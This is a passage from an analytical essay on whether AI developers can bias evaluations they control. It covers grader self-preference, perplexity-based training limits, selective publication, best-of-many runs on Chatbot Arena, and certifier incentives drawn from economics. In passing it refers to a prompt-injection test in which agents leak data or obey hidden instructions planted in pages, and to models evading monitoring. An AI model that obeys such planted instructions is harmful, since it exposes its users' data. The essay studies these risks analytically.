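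They repeated four earlier studies in this way, using 37,448 pairs of answers, and found that this uncertainty accounted for 89.6 per cent of the self-preference the original methods had measured. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles from the 2024 study, GPT-4 favoured its own inferior summaries about 18 percentage points less than other models' inferior summaries, though this result rested on only 59 examples. Some large models kept a substantial bias, so the average, though reassuring, is a poor guide to any particular grader. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B favoured its own wrong answers by 23 points more than other models' wrong answers.

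Someone choosing a grader for one agent needs to compare how different graders judge the same answers. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison for Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi, four families of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Graders from each family compared answers from every pair of families, in both orders, making 9,312 judgements in total. No grader marked its own answers. On average, a family's answers received 6.7 points more support from the grader in that family than from the other three. The difference ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma.

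Their first, more obvious calculation compared each grader's support for its own family with its support for the others. This made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi almost neutral, which was misleading because Qwen's answers were better. When the researchers compared graders on the same answers, Qwen and Yi had the same bias, 7.6 points. Adding blind human ratings as a check on quality did not reduce the measured bias.

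Familiarity is one likely reason for the family effect. Text from a grader's own family was about twice as predictable to it, word for word, as text from other families. Allowing for this cut the family effect by 61 per cent, although the researchers don't claim that familiarity caused it. A developer could introduce this bias just by using its own model as the grader, without designing the grader to be biased.

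Hiding which model wrote each answer doesn't seem to do much to reduce models' bias towards their own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested models on medical answers, and every model ranked its own answer higher than outside graders did. Even Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1 per cent of judgements, ranked them higher than the other graders did. Hiding the names removed only about 8 per cent of the bias.

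These results support the view that the choice of grader affects scores. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the mix of model families on a panel of graders altered 18.5 per cent of outcomes compared with a balanced panel. It is less certain that this effect helps OpenAI through Promptfoo. The models in their study all date from 2024 and chose the better of two answers, whereas Promptfoo's grader decides whether one response breaks a rule. None of the experiments measured how GPT-5 grades attacks on OpenAI's agents and on competitors' agents. That test would be fairly easy to run, since anyone can grade the same set of responses with models from several companies.

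### GDPval, which a competitor won

A developer's model doesn't always score best on an evaluation the developer controls. In September 2025 OpenAI released GDPval, an evaluation based on real work, such as legal documents and engineering plans, from 44 occupations. Experts compared the models' work with that of human professionals without knowing which was which. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5, and OpenAI published the result.

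GDPval is good evidence that developers do not always use their control to favour themselves. OpenAI probably reduced the risk of bias by relying on human experts who could not see the models' names. But GDPval does not show that OpenAI's choices had no effect on the scores, and it is a single case that OpenAI was free not to publish.

### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began to disagree about the more basic choice of what to measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards.

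Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If p is the probability the model gives to the token that comes next, the loss is the average of −ln p over many tokens, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity means better predictions and, in general, a more capable model.

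Pachocki proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI. Developers usually gain from better scores, but under such a limit they would gain from worse ones, because they would be allowed to keep developing a model that appeared less capable.

Even the unit of measurement could favour one company. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their average losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8, and the second model appears closer to the limit. A simple limit on loss per token would therefore restrain Anthropic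 before OpenAI. OpenAI employees replied that they had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference was easy. They were probably right about the adjustment, since one can divide by the number of characters instead. But the company proposing the measure had less reason than a competitor to look for the problem.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

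One problem with a limit on loss is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks and receive feedback. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical losses, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

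The index in this argument is Anthropic's internal version of one from the research group Epoch AI, so Kaplan was judging a competitor's measure with one that Anthropic calculates itself. Other evidence supports the argument, though. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) noted that OpenAI's own graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that open-weight models with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall, but was unsure whether this would hold for the leading developers' closed models. Pachocki had also listed advances outside pretraining among the proposal's difficulties.

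Kaplan's second objection, according to a Chinese-language report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), was that developers could cheat while sacrificing almost nothing, by adjusting training so that the loss looked worse but the model stayed just as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produces the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary English is infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick at once, but might miss a subtler one, such as an unusual choice of training data.

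The third objection was that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to make models act against their developers' intentions. Kaplan wants to track loss alongside the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures would cover more of what matters, but each requires someone to choose tasks, graders and a level of elicitation, which gives developers more ways to influence the result. Kaplan also proposed placing outside auditors in the companies to verify the figures. Larsen and colleagues would support even a limit on perplexity alone if a reasonable third party adjudicated it, but Pachocki's proposal did not name one.

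## How a developer that runs its own tests can choose what to publish

Nobody required Anthropic to publish its loss figures, and it could have kept them private if they had weakened Kaplan's argument. Developers have the same freedom with most of their test results. A developer could use a fair test and an accurate grader and still mislead its customers by publishing some results and withholding others. Outsiders would find this hard to correct because they cannot examine tests they don't know about.

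### Why silence can count as bad news

Economists argue that selective disclosure should fail. Suppose a third of the agents on the market are good and worth $90 a month to a bank, a third are middling and worth $60, and a third are bad and worth $30. Each developer knows from its own tests which kind of agent it has, but the bank can't tell without seeing the results.

If no developer publishes a result, the bank pays the average, $60, for each agent. The developer of a good agent can get $90 by publishing its result, so it publishes. The remaining agents are middling or bad and worth $45 on average, so the developer of a middling agent publishes too and gets $60. That leaves only the bad agents. The bank works this out and pays $30 for any agent without a published result, so developers of bad agents gain nothing by withholding their results.

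This is known as unravelling, because sellers leave the silent group one after another, starting with those who have the best products. Milgrom (1981) proved it in *Good News and Bad News* for a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but cannot misreport them. If reporting costs nothing and the buyer can detect that something is missing, the buyer assumes the worst, and the salesman's best response is to reveal everything. Grossman reached a similar result the same year in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*.

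Something like this probably happens with the best-known AI tests. If one large developer launches a model without a score on a coding test that all the others report, customers can guess that the model did poorly.

### When buyers cannot tell whether a seller ran the test

The argument fails if some sellers have nothing to report and cannot prove that. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) used this to explain why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move their company's share price.

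Suppose there are 600 agents, and only half of the developers have tested theirs. The 300 untested agents are a mixture of all three kinds, worth $60 on average. Among the tested agents, 100 are bad, and their developers don't publish the results. The bank sees 400 agents with no published results, which are worth $52.50 on average, and pays that for each. A developer that knows its agent is bad now gets $52.50 by withholding the result and $30 by publishing it. A developer that knows its agent is middling still publishes, since $60 is more than $52.50.

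The bank does not overpay on average, because it has allowed for the hidden failures. The developers that never ran the test lose money instead, because they sell agents worth $60 on average for $52.50. A less careful bank that drew no conclusion from silence would pay $60 and lose money.

Hiding bad results becomes less profitable as testing becomes more common. If 90 per cent of developers had tested their agents, and the bank knew this, silence would be worth only $37.50. Dye, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, found a similar effect when investors may learn whether a company has information. The more likely they are to know, the worse the news has to be before the company withholds it.

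Customers know that leading developers test their models before release, but usually not which tests they ran, how many times, or on which versions. OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo may help a little, because a company that owns a prompt-injection test can hardly claim that it couldn't test its own agents. A customer could reasonably ask for the result and be suspicious if OpenAI refused. But Promptfoo's many plugins and settings mean the test could be run in many ways, and the customer would not know whether the result it received was the only one.

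Companies also publish more bad news than these models predict. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, suggests that managers may want a reputation for candour or fear lawsuits if they withhold bad news. Wanting a reputation for candour could explain why OpenAI published GDPval results that ranked Anthropic's model first.

### Choosing the test as well as the result

So far the developers have all had the same test. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, also let the seller choose the test. The seller initially knows no more about the product than buyers do and picks a test in private. The test may produce a result that the seller can prove, or nothing usable. The seller then decides whether to publish. Buyers learn which test the seller took only if the seller publishes a result, and they pay what they expect the product to be worth.

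Using the same three kinds of agent, suppose any test has an even chance of producing nothing usable. The developer can choose between three tests:

| Test | Price after a published result | Price of silence |
|---|---|---|
| Easy: good and middling agents pass | $75 | $52.50 |
| Hard: only good agents pass | $90 | $54 |
| Detailed: shows exactly how good the agent is | $90 or $60 | $52.50 |

Suppose buyers expect developers to take the hard test, so they pay $54 for a silent agent. A developer that takes it has a one-in-six chance of getting $90 and otherwise gets $54, which averages $60. If it secretly takes the easy test, it has a one-in-three chance of getting $75 and otherwise gets $54, because buyers can't see that it switched, and this averages $61. Every developer would therefore switch, and buyers would stop expecting the hard test. Once buyers expect the easy test and pay $52.50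 for silence, switching back to the hard test would average only $58.75.

Under what DeMarzo and colleagues call the minimum principle, sellers end up with the test and publication policy that minimize the price buyers pay when a seller publishes no result. No seller wants that price to be low, but whenever a test would justify a lower one than buyers are paying, a seller can gain by secretly taking that test. The process stops only when no such test is left.

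Reassuringly, the principle implies that a seller choosing between two tests that differ only in accuracy or reliability will choose the better one. With a vaguer test, the seller's silence is less likely to mean a bad result, so buyers pay more when no result is published. Under the principle, the seller prefers the test that makes that price lower.

However, sellers have no reason to provide detail about products that pass. In the table, buyers pay the same price for an agent with no published result whether the test is easy or detailed, because in both cases only the bad agents' results are hidden. If the detailed test costs more or fails more often, the developer will choose the easy one. DeMarzo and colleagues therefore expect simple pass/fail tests to dominate when sellers choose the information.

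Those tests are also too easy. A middling agent that passes the easy test sells for $75, which is $15 too much. If a regulator bans the easy and detailed tests and allows only the hard one, the middling agent fails and sells for $54, only $6 too little, while a good agent passes and sells for its true value of $90. Prices for some silent agents become slightly less accurate, but the average squared gap between price and value falls from 487.5 to 420. The best pass mark for a pass/fail test is halfway between the price of an agent that passes and the price of a silent one, and sellers who choose their own pass mark set it lower. When testing is costly, raising the standard modestly also saves money because fewer sellers take the test.

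The model assumes that buyers do all this arithmetic. Its basic form also assumes that sellers have no idea how good their products are, but an AI developer usually has some idea. In an extension where sellers have private information, those with good news about their products can choose harder tests to set themselves apart. A customer could therefore learn something from a developer's choice of an unusually demanding test, but much less from a pass under an easy limit.

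### The best of several runs

A developer can also run the same test many times and publish the best result. Test scores depend partly on luck, and the best of several scores is usually partly due to good luck.

Suppose a developer tests several equally good variants of a model, and each score equals the true level plus normally distributed noise that averages zero. The higher of two scores averages about 0.56 standard deviations above the true level, the highest of ten about 1.54, and the highest of fifty about 2.25. The first few extra variants raise the best score most, so a developer doesn't need hundreds of them to gain from publishing only that score.

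In the hotel test, suppose the true leak rate is 6 per cent and the limit is 5 per cent. On 200 pages, an agent would leak on 12 on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.4. A single run has roughly a one-in-three chance of passing, with leaks on 10 pages or fewer. If the developer tests ten equally leaky variants, each on 200 freshly generated pages, the chance that at least one passes is 98 per cent. The best-scoring variant would leak on about seven pages on average, or 3.5 per cent. Every number in the published report could be correct, and anyone who reran the grader on the same responses would get the same result.

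Testing the winner again on new pages would remove the effect of luck, and its expected leak rate would return to 6 per cent. If the variants do differ, part of the apparent gain is real. When real differences and noise have the same variance, about half of the winner's lead over the average remains in a second test. Readers can't correct for luck unless they know how many variants the developer tried and how much the scores varied.

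### The private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public website that ranks AI models. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength π and sets the chance that model i beats model j at πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ). This calculation does not correct for a developer entering many variants and keeping only the one with the highest score, which may be partly due to luck.

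In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some developers had tested unreleased variants under code names without having to publish the scores. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to releasing Llama 4, plus another 16 on the site's separate ranking for models that handle images. Google tested 10. The researchers found no private variants from academic laboratories. They also noted that the version on the leaderboard was not guaranteed to be the one customers could use.

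Several of the researchers had a stake in the findings because they worked at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the leaderboard. The study began after one of those models seemed to receive too few votes. The researchers disclosed this in the paper.

The researchers' estimates of how much private testing helps are inconsistent. A summary box gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, while the main text gives about 50 from twenty, both based on simulations. The researchers also entered two identical copies of a Cohere model on the real site. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

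Arena replied that the gap between the identical copies was within the margin of error, and that the simulated gain depended on a spread of scores the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Its own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink towards zero as new votes came in. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note setting out Arena's objections, adds that the simulation confused choosing a better model, which a benchmark should help developers do, with choosing one that scored well by chance.

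Arena is probably right about luck. The margins of error in the identical-copy experiment were about 20 points either way. If those are the usual 95 per cent intervals, the standard deviation is about 10. Picking the best of ten identical models would then add about 15 points, and picking the best of 27 would add about 20. To gain 100 points from ten variants, a developer would need scores with a standard deviation of about 65, so most of the difference between variants would have to be real rather than luck.

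Even a variant that Arena's voters really prefer may not be better for anyone else. Private testing also gives developers more of the site's prompts, which they can use in training. Singh and colleagues trained a small model on different mixtures of data. When they raised the share of Arena data from zero to 70 per cent, the model's win rate against a Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions drawn from the site, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Its score on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell from 66.5 to 65.9 per cent. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses an AI grader and a fixed set of questions, so the result does not measure gains on the live site. The experiment still supports the worry that a model can improve greatly on one kind of test without improving generally. It does not show that Meta or any other developer trained a model this way.

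The site first responded that it published only the score of the model a developer released, so developers could not simply report their highest score. Willison, who writes a blog on AI, found this disappointing. A developer could still release whichever variant scored best, and the public would never see the other scores, which would have shown how well the developer was doing at building useful models.

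Arena promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several variants and to mark the models it had retired. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would label the new score "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. The label addresses lucky scores, though a developer with exactly ten variants would avoid it. Arena did not adopt the researchers' main recommendation, to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants. The abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* presented at the NeurIPS conference later in 2025 still reported 27 private variants but attributed them to "one provider" instead of naming Meta.

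Developers could benefit from selective disclosure on Arena without owning it. But Arena knew how many variants each developer had entered, and outside researchers could detect some of them. If Meta had tested the same 27 variants on its own servers, with its own software or someone else's open-source software, only Meta would have known. OpenAI could likewise have run Promptfoo, which is open source, on its models in private long before it bought the company, so the purchase adds little to its ability to hide its own results. The purchase may matter more for comparisons between developers' models. If its terms with customers allowed it, OpenAI could use the tests of rival models that reach Promptfoo's servers and publish only the comparisons that favoured its own models.

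### Drug trials and their sponsors

Drug companies have been testing their own products for decades, so researchers can measure how much results depend on who pays. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares trials of the same pairs of drugs under different sponsors. Comparing all company-funded trials with others would be misleading, because companies tend to fund trials of more effective drugs and to test them against weaker competitors.

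For example, Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, paid for 14 trials comparing it with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. All of these trials were double-blind, meaning neither patients nor the staff assessing them knew who had received which drug.

The method also accounts for differences in how patients respond in different trials. In trials of the antidepressant paroxetine that had ties to its maker, 47 per cent of patients on the drug responded, compared with 31 per cent on a placebo, a difference of 16 percentage points. In trials without such ties, the figures were 25 and 23 per cent, a difference of 2 points. The sponsorship effect for this comparison is therefore 14 points.

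Across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug's measured advantage was 0.17 standard deviations larger when its maker sponsored the trial. The average advantage was 0.35, so sponsorship made a drug look about 49 per cent more effective. The effect rose to 83 per cent in comparisons that used only company-funded trials, where rival companies had opposite interests. If a similar pattern holds in AI, a developer's tests of its competitors' models would be less reliable than one would expect from its tests of its own models alone.

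Oostrom found that sponsored trials did not differ much from the others in dose, length or number of patients, and that the measured features of trial design explained only about 4 per cent of the effect. That estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from minus 38 to 45 per cent, and sponsors may have influenced features that the data did not record.

Unpublished trials explained much more of the sponsorship effect. Oostrom had results from 77 of them, and adding each one once reduced the effect by 20 per cent. Of 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, only 23 per cent, or roughly one in four, had results in the data. Counting each known unpublished trial four times to allow for the missing ones would reduce the effect by about half. If three trials were missing for every trial in the data, published or not, and they resembled the known unpublished ones,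 the effect would fall by about 90 per cent. These estimates also have large standard errors, and they depend on guesses about unseen trials. They still suggest that companies can make their drugs look much better by withholding results, even when they run each trial properly. The effect was smaller after medical journals began to require advance registration in 2005, although other rules and habits changed at about the same time.

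AI developers have more freedom than drug companies in both respects. Antidepressant trials use standard rating scales, whereas a developer can choose its own attacks and grader, so design may account for more of any bias in AI tests. Repeating a test is also far cheaper. A late-stage drug trial costs $35 million on average, while a developer that already has the tools pays mainly for computing to rerun the hotel test. But outsiders can test an AI model much more easily than a drug. Once a model is on sale, a university or a competitor can run the missing test and publish the result, unless the developer's terms forbid it. They cannot do this for a model that the developer uses only internally, or for the variants it tried and discarded.

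## When a certifier has reason to be honest

Most customers will not rerun a developer's tests. They rely on a certifier (or certification intermediary), which examines a seller's product and reports on its quality to buyers. Testing laboratories, auditors and credit-rating agencies do this. The seller often pays the certifier, because a good report lets the seller charge more. But the report is worth paying for only while buyers believe it, so a certifier that passes bad products puts its income at risk.

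If that risk is large enough, a developer might not run a lenient test even when it would gain from one. The argument against ownership assumes that reputation, law and competition are too weak to deter lenient testing. Economists have worked out when a certifier's reputation is enough to keep it honest.

### Honest certificates that reveal little

*Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) studies a monopoly certifier that commits in advance to what it will publish and always keeps that commitment. Sellers know how good their products are, but buyers don't. Lizzeri found that the certifier does best by revealing only whether a product meets a minimum standard, and that it can still take much of the gain from trade.

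In the example of the agents worth $90, $60 and $30, each sells for $60 without any proof of quality. Suppose a certifier gives a certificate to any developer that pays $30, without testing anything. The bank assumes an agent without a certificate is a bad one and offers $30. An agent with a certificate could be any of the three kinds, so the bank offers $60. After the fee, the developer keeps $30, the same as without a certificate, so every developer may as well buy one. The certifier collects $30 per agent, and the bank learns nothing about which agents are better.

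An accurate test would earn the certifier less. At $30, only developers of good and middling agents would buy it, which would bring in $20 per agent on the market. If only developers of good agents bought it, they would pay at most $45, which would bring in $15 per agent on the market.

The example depends on the bank treating an agent without a certificate as bad, and on developers knowing exactly what they are selling. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) assumes instead that sellers start out not knowing the quality of their product. The certifier offers an informative test but prices it so that only some sellers take it, and those with bad results can pass their products off as untested, as in Dye's model. AI developers know some things about their products but not everything, like the sellers in *Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026). There,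 a monopoly certifier gets sellers to reveal everything they already know but does too little new testing, and sometimes none.

Lizzeri found that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure. In the example, the developer of a good agent keeps only $30 of the $60 it sells for. A rival certifier charging $10 for an accurate test would leave the developer with $80.

The certifier could also charge according to the result. If it ran an accurate test and charged $60 for the top certificate, $30 for the middle one and nothing for the lowest, it would still average $30 per agent, and the bank would learn everything. Pollrich and Strausz (2023) prove in *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification* that this works generally, and that flat fees can earn the certifier just as much, but only with vaguer certificates. However, a certifier paid by result has a reason to hand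 out top certificates. The AI Evaluator Forum's condition that no payment should depend on the findings removes that reason, but may lead to less detailed reports.

An outside certifier can be honest without being very informative. Harbaugh and Rasmusen note in *Coarse Grades* that pass/fail certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratories typically keep exact test results confidential. A developer that published detailed results from its own tool might tell customers more than an outside firm that published only a pass, if customers could believe the details.

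### High fees and future business

Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, dropped the assumption that certifiers keep their word and asked when one would turn down a bribe. In the model, a new seller arrives in each period with one product. In dollar terms, the product is worth between $0 and $100 to buyers, with every value equally likely. Only the seller knows the value at first. Buyers learn it after using the product, and if a certificate turns out to be false, they never trust that certifier again.

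Suppose the certifier can test products at no cost and charges $25 for a certificate. Sellers with products worth more than $50 buy certificates. The others sell without one, for an average of $25. The certifier therefore earns $25 in half of all periods, or an average of $12.50 per period. The seller of a worthless product could get $100 with a false certificate and $25 with none, so it would pay a bribe of up to $75. A $75 bribe equals six periods of honest income, and the certifier will refuse it only if its future income is worth at least $75 today.

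Low fees make it harder for a certifier to stay honest. At $10, more sellers buy certificates, but the certifier's income falls to $8 per period and the highest bribe rises to $90, more than eleven periods' income. A $25 fee earns the most, but honesty is slightly easier at $29 because bribes are smaller. Strausz concluded that honest certification can require a higher fee than a monopolist would otherwise choose.

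Competition has a similar effect to low fees. If two certifiers share the work equally at a fee of $25, each earns $6.25 per period, and the $75 bribe is worth twelve periods' income instead of six. This result counts against competition while Lizzeri's favors it, because the two rest on different assumptions. Competing certifiers have reason to offer more detailed reports, but each also has less income to lose if buyers catch it lying. A market with many small AI evaluators could therefore produce more information but make it less reliable.

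Strausz also allows for bribes that are worth less to the certifier than they cost the seller. Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved the false accounts of the energy company Enron, allegedly received lucrative extra work instead of cash. By contrast, a seller that certifies its own product keeps the whole gain. Strausz's example is Sony Pictures, which paid a $325,000 fine in 2002 for inventing favourable reviews of its films and attributing them to a real newspaper. A developer that tests its own models with a tool it owns is in the same position.

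Owners have reputations to protect too, and Strausz compared their incentives with those of outside certifiers. In the model, producers take turns selling, and each can either vouch for its own product or use an outside certifier. The certifier works for all of them, so it has income at stake in every period, while each producer has to wait for its next turn. If testing is free and bribes keep their full value, the certifier is easier to trust only when there are at least three producers. With fewer, the producer's own reputation is the better guarantee. Large AI developers sell to customers every day, so this result somewhat favours ownership. But it assumes that buyers always discover a product's quality by using it, and a bank won't find out that its AI agent would obey a hidden instruction if the agent never encounters one.

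### Trusting buyers and shopping for ratings

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models a case where detection is less certain. The certifier is a rating agency, which judges how likely an investment is to default. The company selling the investment (the issuer) sees the proposed rating first and pays only if it decides to publish it. No issuer buys a bad rating, so the agency earns its fee only by giving a good one. If the agency gives a good rating against its own analysis, investors catch it only if the investment defaults.

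The agency tells the truth if its fee is smaller than the expected loss to its reputation from lying. Suppose its analysis is right 90 per cent of the time, and bad investments default 20 per cent of the time. If it approves an investment it judged to be bad, the chance of default is 0.9 × 0.2, or 18 per cent. If a default would lose the agency $20 million in future profit, its expected loss from lying is $3.6 million, and it would lie for any fee above that.

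Some investors in the model see the conflict of interest, and others take ratings at face value. The trusting ones pay more for an investment with an inflated rating, which lets the agency charge a higher fee for that rating. In boom times there are more trusting investors and fewer defaults, so the agency gains more from lying and is less likely to get caught.

Even honest agencies can mislead these investors if the issuer shops for ratings. If each agency wrongly approves 10 per cent of bad investments and their errors are unrelated, an issuer that asks two agencies and publishes only the better rating has a 19 per cent chance of getting a bad investment approved. Bolton and colleagues found that a market with two honest agencies can be less efficient than a market with one honest agency, though it is still more efficient than a market with one agency that inflates its ratings.

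In their model, making issuers pay in advance and publish every rating would solve both problems. Advance payment alone would remove the agency's reason to inflate ratings, but issuers could still suppress bad ones. An agency that is paid regardless of its findings may also spend less on investigating, so Bolton and colleagues suggest that regulators oversee its methods.

### A condition for honesty

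These models of reputation share a simple calculation. Let b be what a certifier gains from a lenient report, p the chance that someone detects it, and V the future value the certifier would then lose. A lenient report brings in b and costs p × V on average. A certifier that cares only about money therefore stays honest if

p × V ≥ b.

Suppose an outside certifier would gain $1 million from a lenient report, perhaps in further work from a grateful developer. If it has a 10 per cent chance of getting caught and would then lose $20 million of future business, its expected loss is $2 million. That is more than it would gain, so it has a financial reason to be honest.

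If the developer buys the certifier, the gain from leniency becomes everything the developer makes from the lenient report, say $50 million in extra sales, rather than just the certifier's share. The developer also risks its own reputation, worth say $1 billion, so V rises to $1.02 billion. With a 10 per cent chance of detection, the expected loss is $102 million, which exceeds the gain, so the certifier is still honest. With only a 1 per cent chance, the expected loss is $200,000 for the outside certifier and $10.2 million for the owned one. Both would be lenient, because in each case the expected loss is smaller than the gain.

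The answer changes with the reputation the developer has at stake:

| Certifier | Developer's reputation at stake | Lowest chance of detection that keeps it honest |
|---|---|---|
| Outside | None | 5% |
| Owned | $100 million | 41.7% |
| Owned | $480 million | 10% |
| Owned | $980 million | 5% |
| Owned | $2 billion | 2.5% |

If the chance of detection is 10 per cent and the developer has less than $480 million at stake, only the outside certifier is honest. The two certifiers are equally easy to keep honest when the developer has $980 million at stake, because ownership then multiplies both the gain from dishonesty and the possible loss by 50. Above $980 million, the owned certifier is easier to keep honest. For example, with $2 billion at stake and a 4 per cent chance of detection, only the owned certifier is honest.

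All these amounts are invented, and the value of the developer's reputation is the hardest to estimate. It includes only what the company would lose if customers learned about the lenient report, not the value of the whole company. A large developer might lose few customers over one weak grader, especially if it could plausibly call the grader a mistake. The certifier's own $20 million might also shrink after the sale if customers already trust its results less because of who owns it.

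Strausz's certifier can take a bribe from only one seller at a time, whereas a developer that slants a tool's default grader could gain every time a customer uses it. But having more customers also means that more people might notice. If each of 100 customers independently had a 1 per cent chance of spotting the slant, the chance that at least one did would be 63 per cent.

Legal liability can add to the loss from making false claims. Xu, Stinchcombe and Whinston found in *Buying Truth in a Competitive Market* that making organisations liable for their own false statements strongly deters such statements and increases outsiders' trust. But making the certifier more liable can reduce trust when organisations have to buy certification whatever it costs. This suggests that penalties should fall on a developer that makes false claims about its models, whether or not it owns the evaluation tool.

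Ownership therefore increases what a certifier can gain from leniency, as the argument against ownership assumes, but it also increases what the certifier can lose. Whether reputation restrains the developer depends on how likely it is to be caught and how much it would then lose. Theory alone is not enough to estimate either.

### Bias, error and buyers who cannot judge

The condition assumes that a certifier knows when it is being lenient. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) argues that most lenient auditors probably don't realize they are being lenient. People with a stake in a conclusion, including professionals, notice the evidence for it and look harder for faults in the evidence against it. Most believe they are being fair, so a penalty for lying does little to deter them.

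Moore and colleagues describe how an auditor could approve false accounts without ever deciding to. In the first year, the auditor allows a practice at the edge of the rules. In the second, the client goes slightly further, and objecting would mean admitting that the first decision was wrong. By the fourth, the auditor and client are covering up together. An engineer at a developer might similarly decide, defensibly, that the hotel agent hasn't leaked anything if it drafts the stolen email without sending it. A year later, the same engineer might excuse an agent that sends the email to an address that doesn't work.

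The people making these choices also face different incentives from their company. The company may risk a reputation worth a billion dollars, but an auditor's career can depend on keeping one client happy this year, while any scandal is uncertain and far off. Arthur Andersen had an internal group whose job was to hold its auditors to high standards, but senior management overruled it on Enron.

Experiments support part of this account. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) found in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* that affiliation with an interested party swayed people's private judgements as well as their public statements, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. The evidence from real audits is less settled, because some studies found that high consulting fees biased auditors and others disputed this. One critic, Nelson, wanted more data before any reform. Bazerman,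 Moore and colleagues (2006) replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* that doing nothing was riskier.

If unconscious bias is common, developers' ownership of evaluation tools is more harmful than the condition implies. A developer's staff have a stake in its success, which is enough to bias them, and its larger reputation deters only deliberate leniency. Reputation can still help indirectly by giving managers a reason to pay for blind grading or outside checks before anything goes wrong.

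Honest mistakes also weaken the condition. Bolton and colleagues assume that investors can tell a lie from an error after a default. If they can't, an honest certifier will sometimes lose its reputation too, so it has less to gain from staying honest. Let q be the chance that buyers punish an honest certifier for a mistake. The condition becomes (p − q) × V ≥ b. If p is 10 per cent and q is 6 per cent, lying adds only $800,000 to the outside certifier's expected loss. It adds $40.8 million to the owned certifier's, because $1 billion of the developer's reputation is also at stake. Both amounts are now too small to prevent leniency. AI graders make many honest mistakes, so a developer could often blame a slanted result on one.

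Detection also matters only if buyers react to it. Suppose someone publishes proof that a default grader misses a third of failures, but half of the tool's customers never read or understand it. If V falls by half as a result, at a 10 per cent chance of detection the outside certifier's expected loss equals its $1 million gain, and the owned certifier's expected loss is $51 million, just above its $50 million gain. If slightly fewer customers paid attention, leniency would be profitable for both.

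## What happened when issuers paid for credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies have faced this calculation for decades. They grade bonds, which are loans that investors can trade. On the Standard & Poor's (S&P) scale, AAA is the safest grade, and anything below BBB− is speculative, or "junk". The borrower, or issuer, pays less interest if its bond is rated higher, and since the 1970s it has usually paid the agency for the rating as well. Researchers can check whether generous ratings were right by looking at which bonds later default.

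### The switch from investors to issuers

John Moody published the first bond ratings in 1909, mostly for railroads, and sold them to investors in manuals. White's *Credit Rating Agencies and the Financial Crisis* describes how regulators later gave ratings legal force. In 1936 they barred US banks from holding bonds rated speculative in "recognized rating manuals". Insurance and pension regulators followed with similar rules. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, created a category of approved agencies, starting with Moody's, S&P and Fitch. It approved only four more in the next 25 years, and mergers brought the number back to three by the end of 2000.

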